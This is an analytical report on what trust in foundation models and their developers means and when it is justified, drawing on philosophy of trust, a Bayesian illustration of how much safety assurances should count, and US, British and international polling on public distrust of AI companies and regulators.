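# Public distrust of foundation models and their developers, and what would make the models trustworthy

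## What trust in a foundation model means, and when it is justified

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many others adapt for different uses. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the training consists of predicting what comes next in a very large collection of text and other material. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings rather than on rules written by programmers, and even the people who trained it can only partly interpret those settings. Because the model is general, the same one may help a student with an essay and summarise a patient's notes in a hospital's software.

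The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. Other firms pay for access and build products with the model, so many people use a foundation model without having heard of its developer. A few developers publish the trained model itself for anyone to run. Legislators, regulators, courts and a small industry of outside testers and auditors scrutinise all these companies, with powers that vary greatly between countries.

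Surveys in many rich countries find that most people have little confidence in the companies that develop foundation models, even as more people use their products. The surveys don't answer the harder question of whether the models and their developers deserve more or less trust than they get.

"I don't trust AI" can refer to at least three things. A woman who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may doubt the answer. She may accept the answer but suspect the developer of keeping the conversation and making money from it. Or she may trust neither but use the chatbot anyway, because she assumes a regulator would have stopped anything really dangerous. An expert group advising the European Commission made similar distinctions in its 2019 guidelines on "trustworthy AI". According to *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), the group wanted trust to cover the technology itself, the people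 and organisations that design and deploy it, and the wider social and technical systems it operates in. We can often learn very little about one of these from evidence about another. For example, a model's high score on a medical exam is evidence about its output, but not about whether the company keeps its promises.

### Trust, distrust and reliance

Much later work on trust starts from the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper on why one person in an organisation trusts another. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Adapted to machines and companies, trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something for a particular purpose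 while being open to harm if it fails.

Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her, which leaves her with hardly any vulnerability to accept. Similarly, if a developer behaves well only because it would otherwise be fined, people may sensibly deal with it, but on this account they are not trusting it.

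What makes a party seem worth trusting? Mayer and colleagues boiled a long list of candidates down to three.

- **Ability** is skill within a specific domain. An excellent analyst may be hopeless with customers, and a model that writes good code may give poor legal advice.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, profit motives aside.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Consistency alone doesn't qualify: a firm that pursues profit at any cost has principles of a sort, but few customers would call that integrity.

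Ability, benevolence and integrity don't always occur together. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't understand the company can damage a protégé's career. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which shapes their attitude before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can judge only by reputation and visible conduct, and benevolence to matter more as the two parties get to know each other. Most members of the public never get to know an AI company in that way. If the same pattern applies to them, their trust should continue to depend largely on whether a developer's actions match its words.

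This model of trust may not carry over to foundation models. It was meant for an identifiable party that the truster sees as acting with volition, which fits a company better than a piece of software. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) calls it "oddly anthropomorphic" to ascribe ability, benevolence and integrity to machines. Ability does seem to apply to a foundation model, since it can be good or bad at a task. Benevolence and integrity make most sense as questions about the developer.

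Mayer and colleagues were also describing perceptions. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a real attribute of the trusted party and for somebody's impression of it. The two need separate names so that we can ask whether they match. Trustworthiness here means the properties that make a model or developer deserve trust for a stated purpose, and perceived trustworthiness means a person's impression of those properties.

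A person who distrusts a company expects it to fail or harm her, and protects herself accordingly. This is more than a lack of trust, since someone who has never thought about Anthropic neither trusts nor distrusts it. Distrust can be the right response. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 2002 book on trust in bioethics Ryan quotes, observed that deceivers attract trust and that trustworthy people often fail to get it, so misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common. The goal should therefore be well-placed trust, which means more trust where it is deserved and less where it isn't. Raising trust across the board would also increase trust in parties who don't deserve it.

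In research on human behaviour, reliance usually means acting on a system's output, whether or not the person claims to trust it. A clerk who distrusts the software but has to use it still relies on it. Philosophers, following Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", distinguish trust from reliance by how people react to failure, since betrayal is a response to failed trust and not to failed reliance alone. Someone who sits on a stool relies on it to hold her weight, but if it collapses she has no cause to feel betrayed, because the stool had no intentions towards her.

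### Can anyone trust a machine?

If Baier is right, "trust in AI" may be a confusion, as Ryan argues. He sorts theories of trust into three families, all of which require that the truster has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent, and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet these conditions. Affective theories also require the trusted party to act out of goodwill towards the truster, and normative theories require it to be answerable for doing what it ought to do. AI fails both requirements because it feels nothing and cannot bear blame. That leaves rational theories, which treat trust as a prediction based on past performance, and Ryan says this is merely reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff properly because he fears the law. They can rely on him but would be foolish to trust him, even though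 on a purely predictive theory they could.

Ryan's practical worry is that if people come to see the system as the trusted party, the company that built it can escape responsibility when the system does harm. He would rather say "reliable AI" and keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* draws the same conclusion about hospitals, and *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the Commission's expert group, was among those who voiced such concerns. Ryan confines his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, but it also applies to foundation models. The argument depends on whether a system can feel and be held responsible, and being able to do more tasks doesn't make it capable of either.

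*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) accepts Baier's distinction but argues that "reliance" is the wrong word for AI, because people attribute intentions to AI systems whether or not the systems have any. This describes users well, but Ryan would say that such users have misplaced their trust. *Making Trust Safe for AI* (Viehoff, 2023) raises the more awkward problem that if only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted. Alberto Giubilini sets out this view on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, on which a tool can be more or less reliable but is not an appropriate object of trust or distrust. Yet "I distrust this chatbot" seems to be a meaningful and useful warning. Viehoff also notes that people ordinarily speak of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route.

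Others have tried to build a theory of trustworthiness that machines can satisfy. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend one on which a system's function determines what it ought to do, and the system is trustworthy to the extent that it does it. A system designed to detect cancer, for example, ought to detect cancer, and it needs no feelings to be trustworthy. It is unclear how well this theory suits a foundation model, which has no single function. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) takes up a dispute between the philosophers Baron and Fan over whether a good track record can make it appropriate to trust a system that nobody can explain. Fan thinks the system's opacity rules this out, but Robertson finds Baron's case for trusting it stronger than Fan allows. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) restates the case for applying the word "trust" only to people and perhaps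 institutions, because they can respond to the trust that others place in them.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", and people on both sides could agree on what matters in practice. A person who depends on a model's answer wants to know whether it is good enough for her purpose, and the same evidence would settle that whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance. Ryan's point about blame still holds whichever word is used. Developers, unlike models, can have obligations to people, break their promises and be held accountable, so talk of trusting "the AI" should never be used to shift responsibility from the developer to the model.

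### Trust that tracks its object

Jacovi and Miller argue that whether trust in a model is justified depends on what the model is trusted to do, which they call the contract. A contract may be explicit or implicit, and might require the model to be correct, protect private data, or treat applicants of different races alike. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trustworthiness is therefore always relative to a contract, and a model may keep one while breaking another in the same conversation. This is awkward for the developers of foundation models, who sell them as good for nearly everything.

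Trust that a model is correct can depend less on its average accuracy than on whether the user can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, a user can tell when to rely on its verdict and when to ignore it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

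Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its interface looks polished. The model may also be good, since a well-funded tool may have both, but her trust is unwarranted even if the tool never fails, because she would trust a worse model behind the same interface just as much. Researchers could test for this by measuring how much people trust a system, secretly making it better or worse, and measuring again. If people's trust doesn't change, it wasn't based on the system's trustworthiness. Jacovi and Miller cite work suggesting that unwarranted trust is a real danger. In one study, an interface raised doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. In another, even data scientists who understood some of the underlying mathematics came to trust models without warrant. Distrust is likewise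 warranted if the model's untrustworthiness causes it, and they consider warranted distrust of a flawed system a good outcome because it allows people to use an imperfect tool safely.

Warranted trust can come from two sources. One is the model's reasoning, if the user can follow it and it matches what she thinks good reasoning looks like, which is hard to achieve with a foundation model. The other is the model's outward behaviour, which people learn about from test sets, from performance in real use, or from experts who vouch for it. Jacovi and Miller observe that trust based on behaviour is trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if a model that cannot keep the contract would fail the evaluation.

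Their account covers trust in a model but not in its developer. Trust in a developer is trust between people, and they say chance plays too large a part in human affairs for a causal definition to work there. Someone who meant to keep a promise, and could have kept it, may fall ill. A slightly looser notion, justified trust, applies to both models and developers. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence of trustworthiness and would fall if that evidence changed. Justified trust can still turn out badly, because good evidence sometimes misleads, but it shares the important feature of warranted trust, which is that bad news can reduce it.

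### The argument that trust runs through institutions

All this assumes that the person deciding whether to trust can examine evidence. Knowles and Richards argue that the public cannot, and they base their theory of public trust on this claim.

1. Most people don't adopt AI. Organisations apply it to them, often without their noticing. In Knowles and Richards's phrase, "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI."
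2. On the standard model, trusting a particular system takes three steps: forming a belief about its trustworthiness, deciding to accept the risk, and acting on the decision.
3. The public stumbles at every step. People lack the expertise to assess one system, let alone hundreds. The risks are hard to grasp and fall partly on society as a whole. And people can't refuse, so there is no action for them to take or withhold.
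4. Modern societies already have a way of coping with things that individuals can't check. People trust that a system has rules, and that someone competent has the power to enforce them.
5. So public trust in AI has to be trust in what Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the means of enforcing them. (The companies are only players within it.)
6. Those rules and means are badly underdeveloped. The public therefore has good reason to withhold its trust, and will go on doing so until they exist and visibly work.

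The fourth step draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who described institutions in terms of three structures: shared signs, such as the white coat that signals a doctor; norms, which stay credible only while people who break them suffer consequences; and power, preferably with checks on it. Applied to AI, this means agreed indicators of trustworthiness, public penalties for harmful systems, and regulators who can compel compliance. Knowles and Richards think documentation ties the three together, but they want it written for expert auditors. They doubt that ordinary people could use it like a food label. Explaining a model's inner workings to the public might even backfire, since it implies that the public is responsible for checking the model.

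The argument predates ChatGPT, and its first premise is weaker now. Many people knowingly choose to use a chatbot and can stop, so a developer they distrust might lose customers in a way that Knowles and Richards thought impossible. The premise holds up better for job applicants whose CVs a model screens. The claim about expertise is, if anything, stronger now. Regular users learn something about how often the answers are wrong on topics they know, but nothing about what the model does in rare cases or what the company does with their data.

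Premise 6 also mixes a normative claim, that the public lacks good grounds for trust without enforcement, with a causal one, that people distrust AI because they sense that enforcement is missing. Reasoning alone can support the normative claim, but the causal claim is an empirical hypothesis, and Knowles and Richards offer no data for it. They themselves mention rival causes, including decades of stories about machines that escape their makers.

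In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to a premise that most of this literature shares, that an authority can certify trustworthiness as a property of a system. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which persons are constituted by their relationships, they describe trust as growing between people over long collaboration. On this view, an audit cannot create trust, and communities that have been surveilled or discriminated against may rationally mistrust even a fully compliant system. This is a plausible account of how trust grows. A certificate can still be good evidence that a model keeps a specific contract, but the account suggests that people may reasonably distrust the model despite such evidence.

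Relying on institutions also shifts people's vulnerability rather than removing it. Someone who depends on a regulator to restrain a developer is exposed to the regulator's incompetence or capture, and must therefore judge its ability and integrity too. Knowles and Richards concede part of this when they recall the US congressional hearings on Facebook, where elected officials struggled with the basics of the technology they were meant to oversee.

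### What an assurance is worth

Whoever does the checking, the public hears a verdict that the model is safe. How much that verdict should change a reasonable person's mind depends on how often an unsafe model would have received the same one. The arithmetic below shows how strongly, using figures invented for illustration.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe, meaning that it keeps some definite contract. The developer then publishes a report describing the model as safe. Suppose also that developers describe 95% of safe models as safe in their reports, and 80% of unsafe ones too. Out of 200 models, half of them safe, 95 safe models and 80 unsafe ones would get favourable reports. Since 95 of those 175 models are safe, the report raises her estimate from 50% to about 54%.

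If she instead replaces the report with a check that passes 95% of safe models but only 20% of unsafe ones, 115 models pass, 95 of them safe, and her credence rises to about 83%. The check and the report give the same results for safe models, so the difference in her credence comes entirely from their results for unsafe ones.

| Source of the verdict | Credence after "safe", starting from 50% | Credence after "safe", starting from 20% | Credence after "unsafe", starting from 50% |
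|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report (95% / 80%) | 54% | 23% | 20% |
| Stricter check (95% / 20%) | 83% | 54% | 6% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. Multiply the odds that the model is safe by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (pass rate of safe models ÷ pass rate of unsafe models)

The ratio is about 1.19 for the report and 4.75 for the check. If it were exactly 1, the verdict would carry no information, even if it was sincere. Jacovi and Miller's standard for a sound evaluation is that no unsafe model could pass it, and passing such a check would justify certainty. It would take about nine independent reports to provide as much evidence as one check, and nine reports from the same company are not independent.

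In the other columns, a person who starts out distrustful, at 20%, has reason to end up at only 23% after the developer's report, so she need not be stubborn or ignorant to be indifferent to it. Developers in this example rarely call a safe model unsafe, so an admission of danger should move someone from 50% down to 20%, a far bigger shift than any reassurance from the developer can produce.

Measuring the pass rates would require a large collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe, and no such collection exists for the harms that people fear most. The rates therefore have to be estimated from indirect signs: who chose the tests, who could suppress a bad result, what the tester had access to, and whether the model could behave differently under test. A member of the public can seldom judge these things, and a weak report and a strong check may reach her as the same headline. If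 both change her trust equally, it doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. She needs someone competent to tell her which kind of assurance she has been given, and some reason to believe that person.

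## How low trust is: what surveys find

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they would rely on an AI company when doing so could harm them. They ask how confident people are that companies will act responsibly, whether they like a particular company, or how they feel about AI in general, so readers have to infer trust from the answers. In the United States, doubters outnumber confident respondents on nearly every version of the question. Both the size of the gap and whether it appears to be growing depend heavily on the wording.

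For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. They found that 59% had "not too much" confidence or none in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The other 41% weren't necessarily confident, because they include people who gave some other answer or none. 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The two percentages add up to 126, so at least 26% of adults doubted both the companies and the government, and the true figure is probably much higher. These people lack the fallback that Knowles and Richards described, which is to trust an authority with the power to restrain a company they can't judge themselves.

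In the 2026 survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, while the share with little or no confidence in the companies was 59% in both years. The usage question had changed since 2024, when Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot and asked only those who had heard at least a little about them. The new wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because the share who had used ChatGPT went from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 with no change of wording.

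### Businesses, AI companies and AI output

Survey respondents may take "AI" to mean a bank's automated helpline, OpenAI, or the summary at the top of a search page. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from Gallup's joint research with Bentley University, found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. This looks worse than Pew's result, but Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, most of which have never trained a model, while Pew's phrase "develop and use" also covers developers. Neither survey measures trust in developers alone.

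The consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight named companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. The poll, conducted by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May 2026, was for Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Google came top with 10%, while 59% chose none of the companies or were unsure. Asking whom people trust *most* is a poor way to measure how much they trust any company, though Veleonis emphasises the result. A voter who trusts Google a good deal, but Microsoft slightly more, would not count towards Google's 10%.

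Among the same voters, positive views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft exceeded negative ones by an average of 20 points, while negative views of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI exceeded positive ones by 20 to 42 points. Google develops foundation models too, and 54% of the voters named it as the company they trusted most for online search. Either their good opinion of Google doesn't extend to its AI, or they don't think of Google as an AI company. If they don't think of it as one, their answers to polls about "AI companies" don't reflect their views of some of the best-liked developers.

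About three in five people in Britain have an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to YouGov polling described in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). Although the headline mentions trust, this figure measures favourability. Someone can dislike a company because its data centres use too much electricity and still expect it to keep its word.

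Trust in AI varies with the task as well as with who makes it. When YouGov asked Britons which tasks they would never trust AI with, 72% chose acting on their behalf without approval for each action, 64% chose making financial decisions, and 42% chose making travel decisions. Some may well change their minds as the products improve, so the 30-point spread is more informative than the individual figures. It suggests that people don't have a single level of trust in AI for every task. Jacovi and Miller's view that trust is always trust to do something in particular seems to describe ordinary opinion fairly well.

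Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted from 21 March to 4 April 2025. Across those countries, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. In a separate study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 53% of employees trusted AI for work.

| Poll | Respondents | What the question was about | Result |
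|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Gallup, 2026 | US adults | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |
| Veleonis, May 2026 | 1,566 US registered voters | Which of eight companies they trust most to develop AI responsibly | 59% name none or are unsure |
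| YouGov, in Hale, autumn 2026 | British adults | Opinion of AI companies | About 60% unfavourable |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI, spring 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Companies that use AI protecting personal data | 48% trust them to |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI, spring 2025 | The same | AI not discriminating | 55% trust it not to |

### Distrust and unfamiliarity

Many people have no particular expectations of an AI company, good or bad, and some polls don't include an option for that. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* covers a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. For each technology leader listed, a majority said they did not trust that person to act responsibly on AI. Distrust was 76% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and about 70% for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting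 him and 65% not. The survey apparently had no "don't know" option, since those two figures add up to 100%.

Many of these young people had probably never heard of Amodei. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a poll of Americans from 1 to 5 October 2026, let people say that they didn't know a name, and 83% did so for Amodei and 65% for Altman. Young adults may follow the industry more closely than their parents, but surely fewer than three-quarters of them have considered how responsible Amodei is. Most were presumably judging technology bosses in general.

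Among people with an opinion of them, Amodei was as unpopular in Navigator's poll as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom far more people know. Amodei was viewed favourably by 6% and unfavourably by 12%, and Zuckerberg by 27% and 53%, so about two-thirds of those with an opinion were against each man. Amodei's percentages are small enough for rounding to matter, and the people who have heard of him are hardly typical of the public. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the less famous leaders would become popular if they were better known.

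Polls also treat "don't know" answers differently, which makes net favourability scores hard to compare. Altman's score was −51 in Veleonis's May poll and −9 in Navigator's October poll, but public opinion of him did not improve by 42 points in between.

### Low compared with what

Amodei has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He added, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and that AI is only the latest instance. If he is right, we can learn little about AI companies in particular from the public's low trust in them. One way to check is to compare how people rate AI companies and other institutions on the same scale.

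In YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Tobacco is a low bar for comparison, since cigarettes kill many of the people who smoke them.

In the American and British polls, respondents trust governments no more than companies on AI. Pew's respondents had less confidence in the government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it. Among Veleonis's voters, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, although 58% wanted more federal regulation. An older British poll, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, found that 18% thought technology companies would develop AI responsibly and 14% had confidence in British governments to regulate it. The findings so far fit Amodei's diagnosis of general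 suspicion.

ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) polled 2,545 US adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 and asked which party they trusted to do a better job on each of thirteen subjects. On AI, 49% trusted neither party, the highest share for any subject. The share was 41% for reducing corruption in government, 29% for the economy and 25% for crime. Navigator Research found a similar gap a week earlier, when 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, against 26% on jobs and the economy. General suspicion of politicians doesn't explain these differences well, because it would presumably lower trust on every subject alike. Something about AI lowers trust further. The reason may be that neither party has a long record on AI to judge, in which case some of these answers express ignorance rather than suspicion.

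### Whether trust is falling

The best-known evidence of a decline is about how people feel about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, half the 2021 share, and most of the rest felt both equally. Nearly all of the 15-point rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share jumped from 38% to 52%. It has been roughly flat since then, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

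People can be concerned about AI without distrusting it or its developers. A person may worry that AI will take her job because she thinks it works well and expects the companies to deliver what they promise.

Trust in the companies themselves has changed little overall. Pew's measure hasn't changed since 2024. The share of Ipsos's respondents who trust their data to companies that use AI was 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but it was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. With a thousand respondents each year, a four-point change would be at the edge of what chance could produce. The share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, which returned it to about its 2023 level of 40%.

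A few measures have improved. Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, though nervousness about these products also rose slightly. Since 2022, the share who see more benefits has risen by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. In the United States, Navigator found 46% favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% in September.

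Navigator's monthly rise followed a White House summit at which President Trump told AI companies to regulate themselves. However, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about this, so it is a doubtful explanation, and the rise may be noise. In a poll the following week, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Asked whether AI was good or bad for them personally, the same people split 50% to 49%. These three results, all from a fortnight in October, could therefore support a headline describing the public as hostile, divided or mildly favourable.

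### Age and party

Flat national totals can hide large movements in opposite directions. Pew's figures for people who are more concerned than excited look like this by age:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among the youngest adults and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Estimates for a single age group have larger errors because the samples are smaller, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell every year, to 56% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Among the youngest adults, it dipped to 39% in 2024 before climbing to 47% in 2025, so the whole rise since 2023 came in the last two years.

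Other pollsters also find young people turning against AI. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In ABC's October poll, 65% of this age group called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that when YouGov asked people in Britain whether they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, 42% of all adults and 55% of those aged 18 to 24 said they would. Four separate surveys in two countries make this the best-supported recent change in opinion about AI. Unfamiliarity can't explain it, because Pew finds that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

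American opinion has also begun to divide by party. In 2024, Pew found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in AI companies. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%, and the total stayed at 59% because the two changes cancelled out. Gallup also found that Republicans are the most trusting group, but their trust in businesses fell the most in the past year, from 41% to 35%.

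Views of the government moved much further. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Joe Biden was president during the 2024 survey and Donald Trump during the 2026 one, so people were probably judging the administration. That can be reasonable, since a new administration brings different regulators and policies. But it doesn't show how much people would trust a regulator that didn't answer to the president. Among the young adults in the CNBC survey, 36% wanted an independent expert body to set the rules for AI, nearly as many as the 40% who preferred the federal government.

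### Differences between countries

In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% did, compared with an average of 54% across all the countries. Trust was nearly as low in Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%). It was 39% in Britain, 49% in Germany, 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. Low trust is common in rich countries, but Singapore is one of the richest, so wealth can't be the whole explanation.

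These comparisons are rough. In spring 2025, the same season as the Ipsos survey, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government to do so and 47% did not. That level of trust is 13 points higher than Ipsos found in the US. The pollsters used different samples, and Ipsos asked about regulating AI responsibly. A person might reasonably think her government capable of regulating AI but unlikely to do it responsibly. If differences in pollster and wording can shift the result by 13 points, a gap of five or ten points between two countries deserves little weight, especially since the surveys also have to be translated.

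The 50-point gap between the United States and Singapore is too large to dismiss in this way. Some of it may still come from habits of answering, since people in some countries are more willing to agree with a pollster's statements, or more reluctant to criticise their government to a stranger. Even a perfectly measured gap would only describe perceived trustworthiness, and Singaporeans' confidence in their country's rules for AI is weak evidence that the rules are excellent.

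People outside the United States who trust their own government or the EU to regulate AI still depend partly on decisions in Washington, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

### Who answers the surveys

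The most reliable of these polls use probability panels, whose members the pollster picks at random from the population and invites to join. Pew's American Trends Panel and the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, which the ABC poll used, both work this way. Many cheaper surveys use people who volunteered online. The pollster can adjust such a sample to have the right proportions of women, pensioners and graduates, but can't easily correct for its members all liking being online enough to fill in questionnaires there.

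Recruiting respondents online matters much more for surveys about AI than for surveys on most subjects, because people who avoid the internet, or who don't want companies to have their data, probably trust AI less than people who volunteer for web surveys. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne–KPMG study, an online survey, were disproportionately urban and educated. The Ipsos survey is also largely online, so where many people are offline, its high figures for trust describe only the connected part of the population. Some of the difference between Asia and the West may therefore reflect who was available to answer.

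Samples can also lean the other way, towards people who seldom use AI. Veleonis's pollster reached registered voters by text and landline, and 60% of them used AI tools rarely or never. In Navigator's poll, 56% of Americans used AI every week. Use grew during 2026, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. People who seldom use AI are likely to be more wary of it, which may be one reason why 68% of Veleonis's voters were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of adults in Pew's survey a month later. Another possible reason is that Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, which 37% did, and a poll without that option would make many of them choose one. Pew's figure is safer to quote because it comes from a random sample of all adults and from an organisation that doesn't sell advice on how to win the public over.

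## Why people distrust: stated reasons and correlations

Knowles and Richards supposed that people distrust AI because they sense that nobody enforces rules on it, but they had no data. Pollsters can ask people why they distrust AI, but people may not know, or may agree with whatever reason the pollster suggests. Researchers can also check which beliefs tend to accompany distrust. This doesn't require people to know their own reasons, but it doesn't show whether the belief or the distrust came first, or whether something else caused both.

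### The Melbourne–KPMG survey

The largest study to try this is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne, funded by the university and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about a thousand per country, between November 2024 and January 2025. They randomly assigned each respondent to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. They adapted Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust to AI, and their version covers both relying on a system's output and sharing information with it.

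Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Willingness was highest for healthcare AI, at 52%, compared with 44% for generative AI and 42% for AI in hiring. More people thought AI gives accurate output and a helpful service (65%) than thought it was safe, secure and ethically sound (52%), so many people who doubt AI evidently think it works. In Finland, where trust was lowest, half thought AI was helpful but only a third thought it was safe and secure.

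Gillespie and colleagues fitted a structural equation model to find out which attitudes best predict trust. The model combines the answers to several questions into a score for each attitude, then estimates how strongly each score predicts trust while holding the others constant. The researchers call the four predictors "drivers".

| Driver | What it combines | Weight | Predicted trust of someone high on this driver |
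|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Belief that laws and safeguards are sufficient; confidence in companies, governments, universities and others to use AI in the public interest | .62 | Above 73% of people |
| Benefits | Expecting AI to bring a range of benefits | .23 | Above 59% |
| Knowledge | Self-rated understanding and skill, AI training, and knowing which common technologies use AI | .11 | Above 54% |
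| Risks | Concern about a range of possible harms | −.08 | Above 47% |

The weights are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on institutions, and average on everything else, has predicted trust .62 standard deviations above average. The last column converts each weight to a rank, assuming trust scores follow a bell curve. Together the drivers account for 79% of the variance in trust.

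Risks may matter more than their low weight in the last row suggests. A weight only reflects differences between people, so a worry that most people share can have a low weight even if it lowers everyone's trust. The share of people with at least moderate concern about the risks is almost the same in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%), although far fewer people in advanced economies trust AI (39%, against 57%).

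The weight for institutions, on the other hand, is probably too large, because the statistical model to some extent uses trust to predict trust. Confidence that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest is already a kind of trust. One of the four questions about safeguards was whether there are enough of them to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI, and someone who trusts AI will almost automatically say yes.

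### Does regulation produce trust?

The belief that regulation is adequate correlates with trust in AI at .67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a strong association for a survey, and one that Knowles and Richards would expect. Gillespie and colleagues write of the "influence" of institutional factors and recommend better regulation partly on this basis. But they warn in their appendix that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred", because each person took the survey only once.

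The causation could run the other way. People who already trust AI see little for the law to prevent, so almost any law will satisfy them. High earners seem to fit this pattern. They are twice as likely as low earners to trust AI, and 69% of them think existing regulation is sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. But only 54% of high earners think AI needs regulation, compared with 72% to 75% of everyone else. They may be satisfied with existing rules mainly because they don't think rules are very important.

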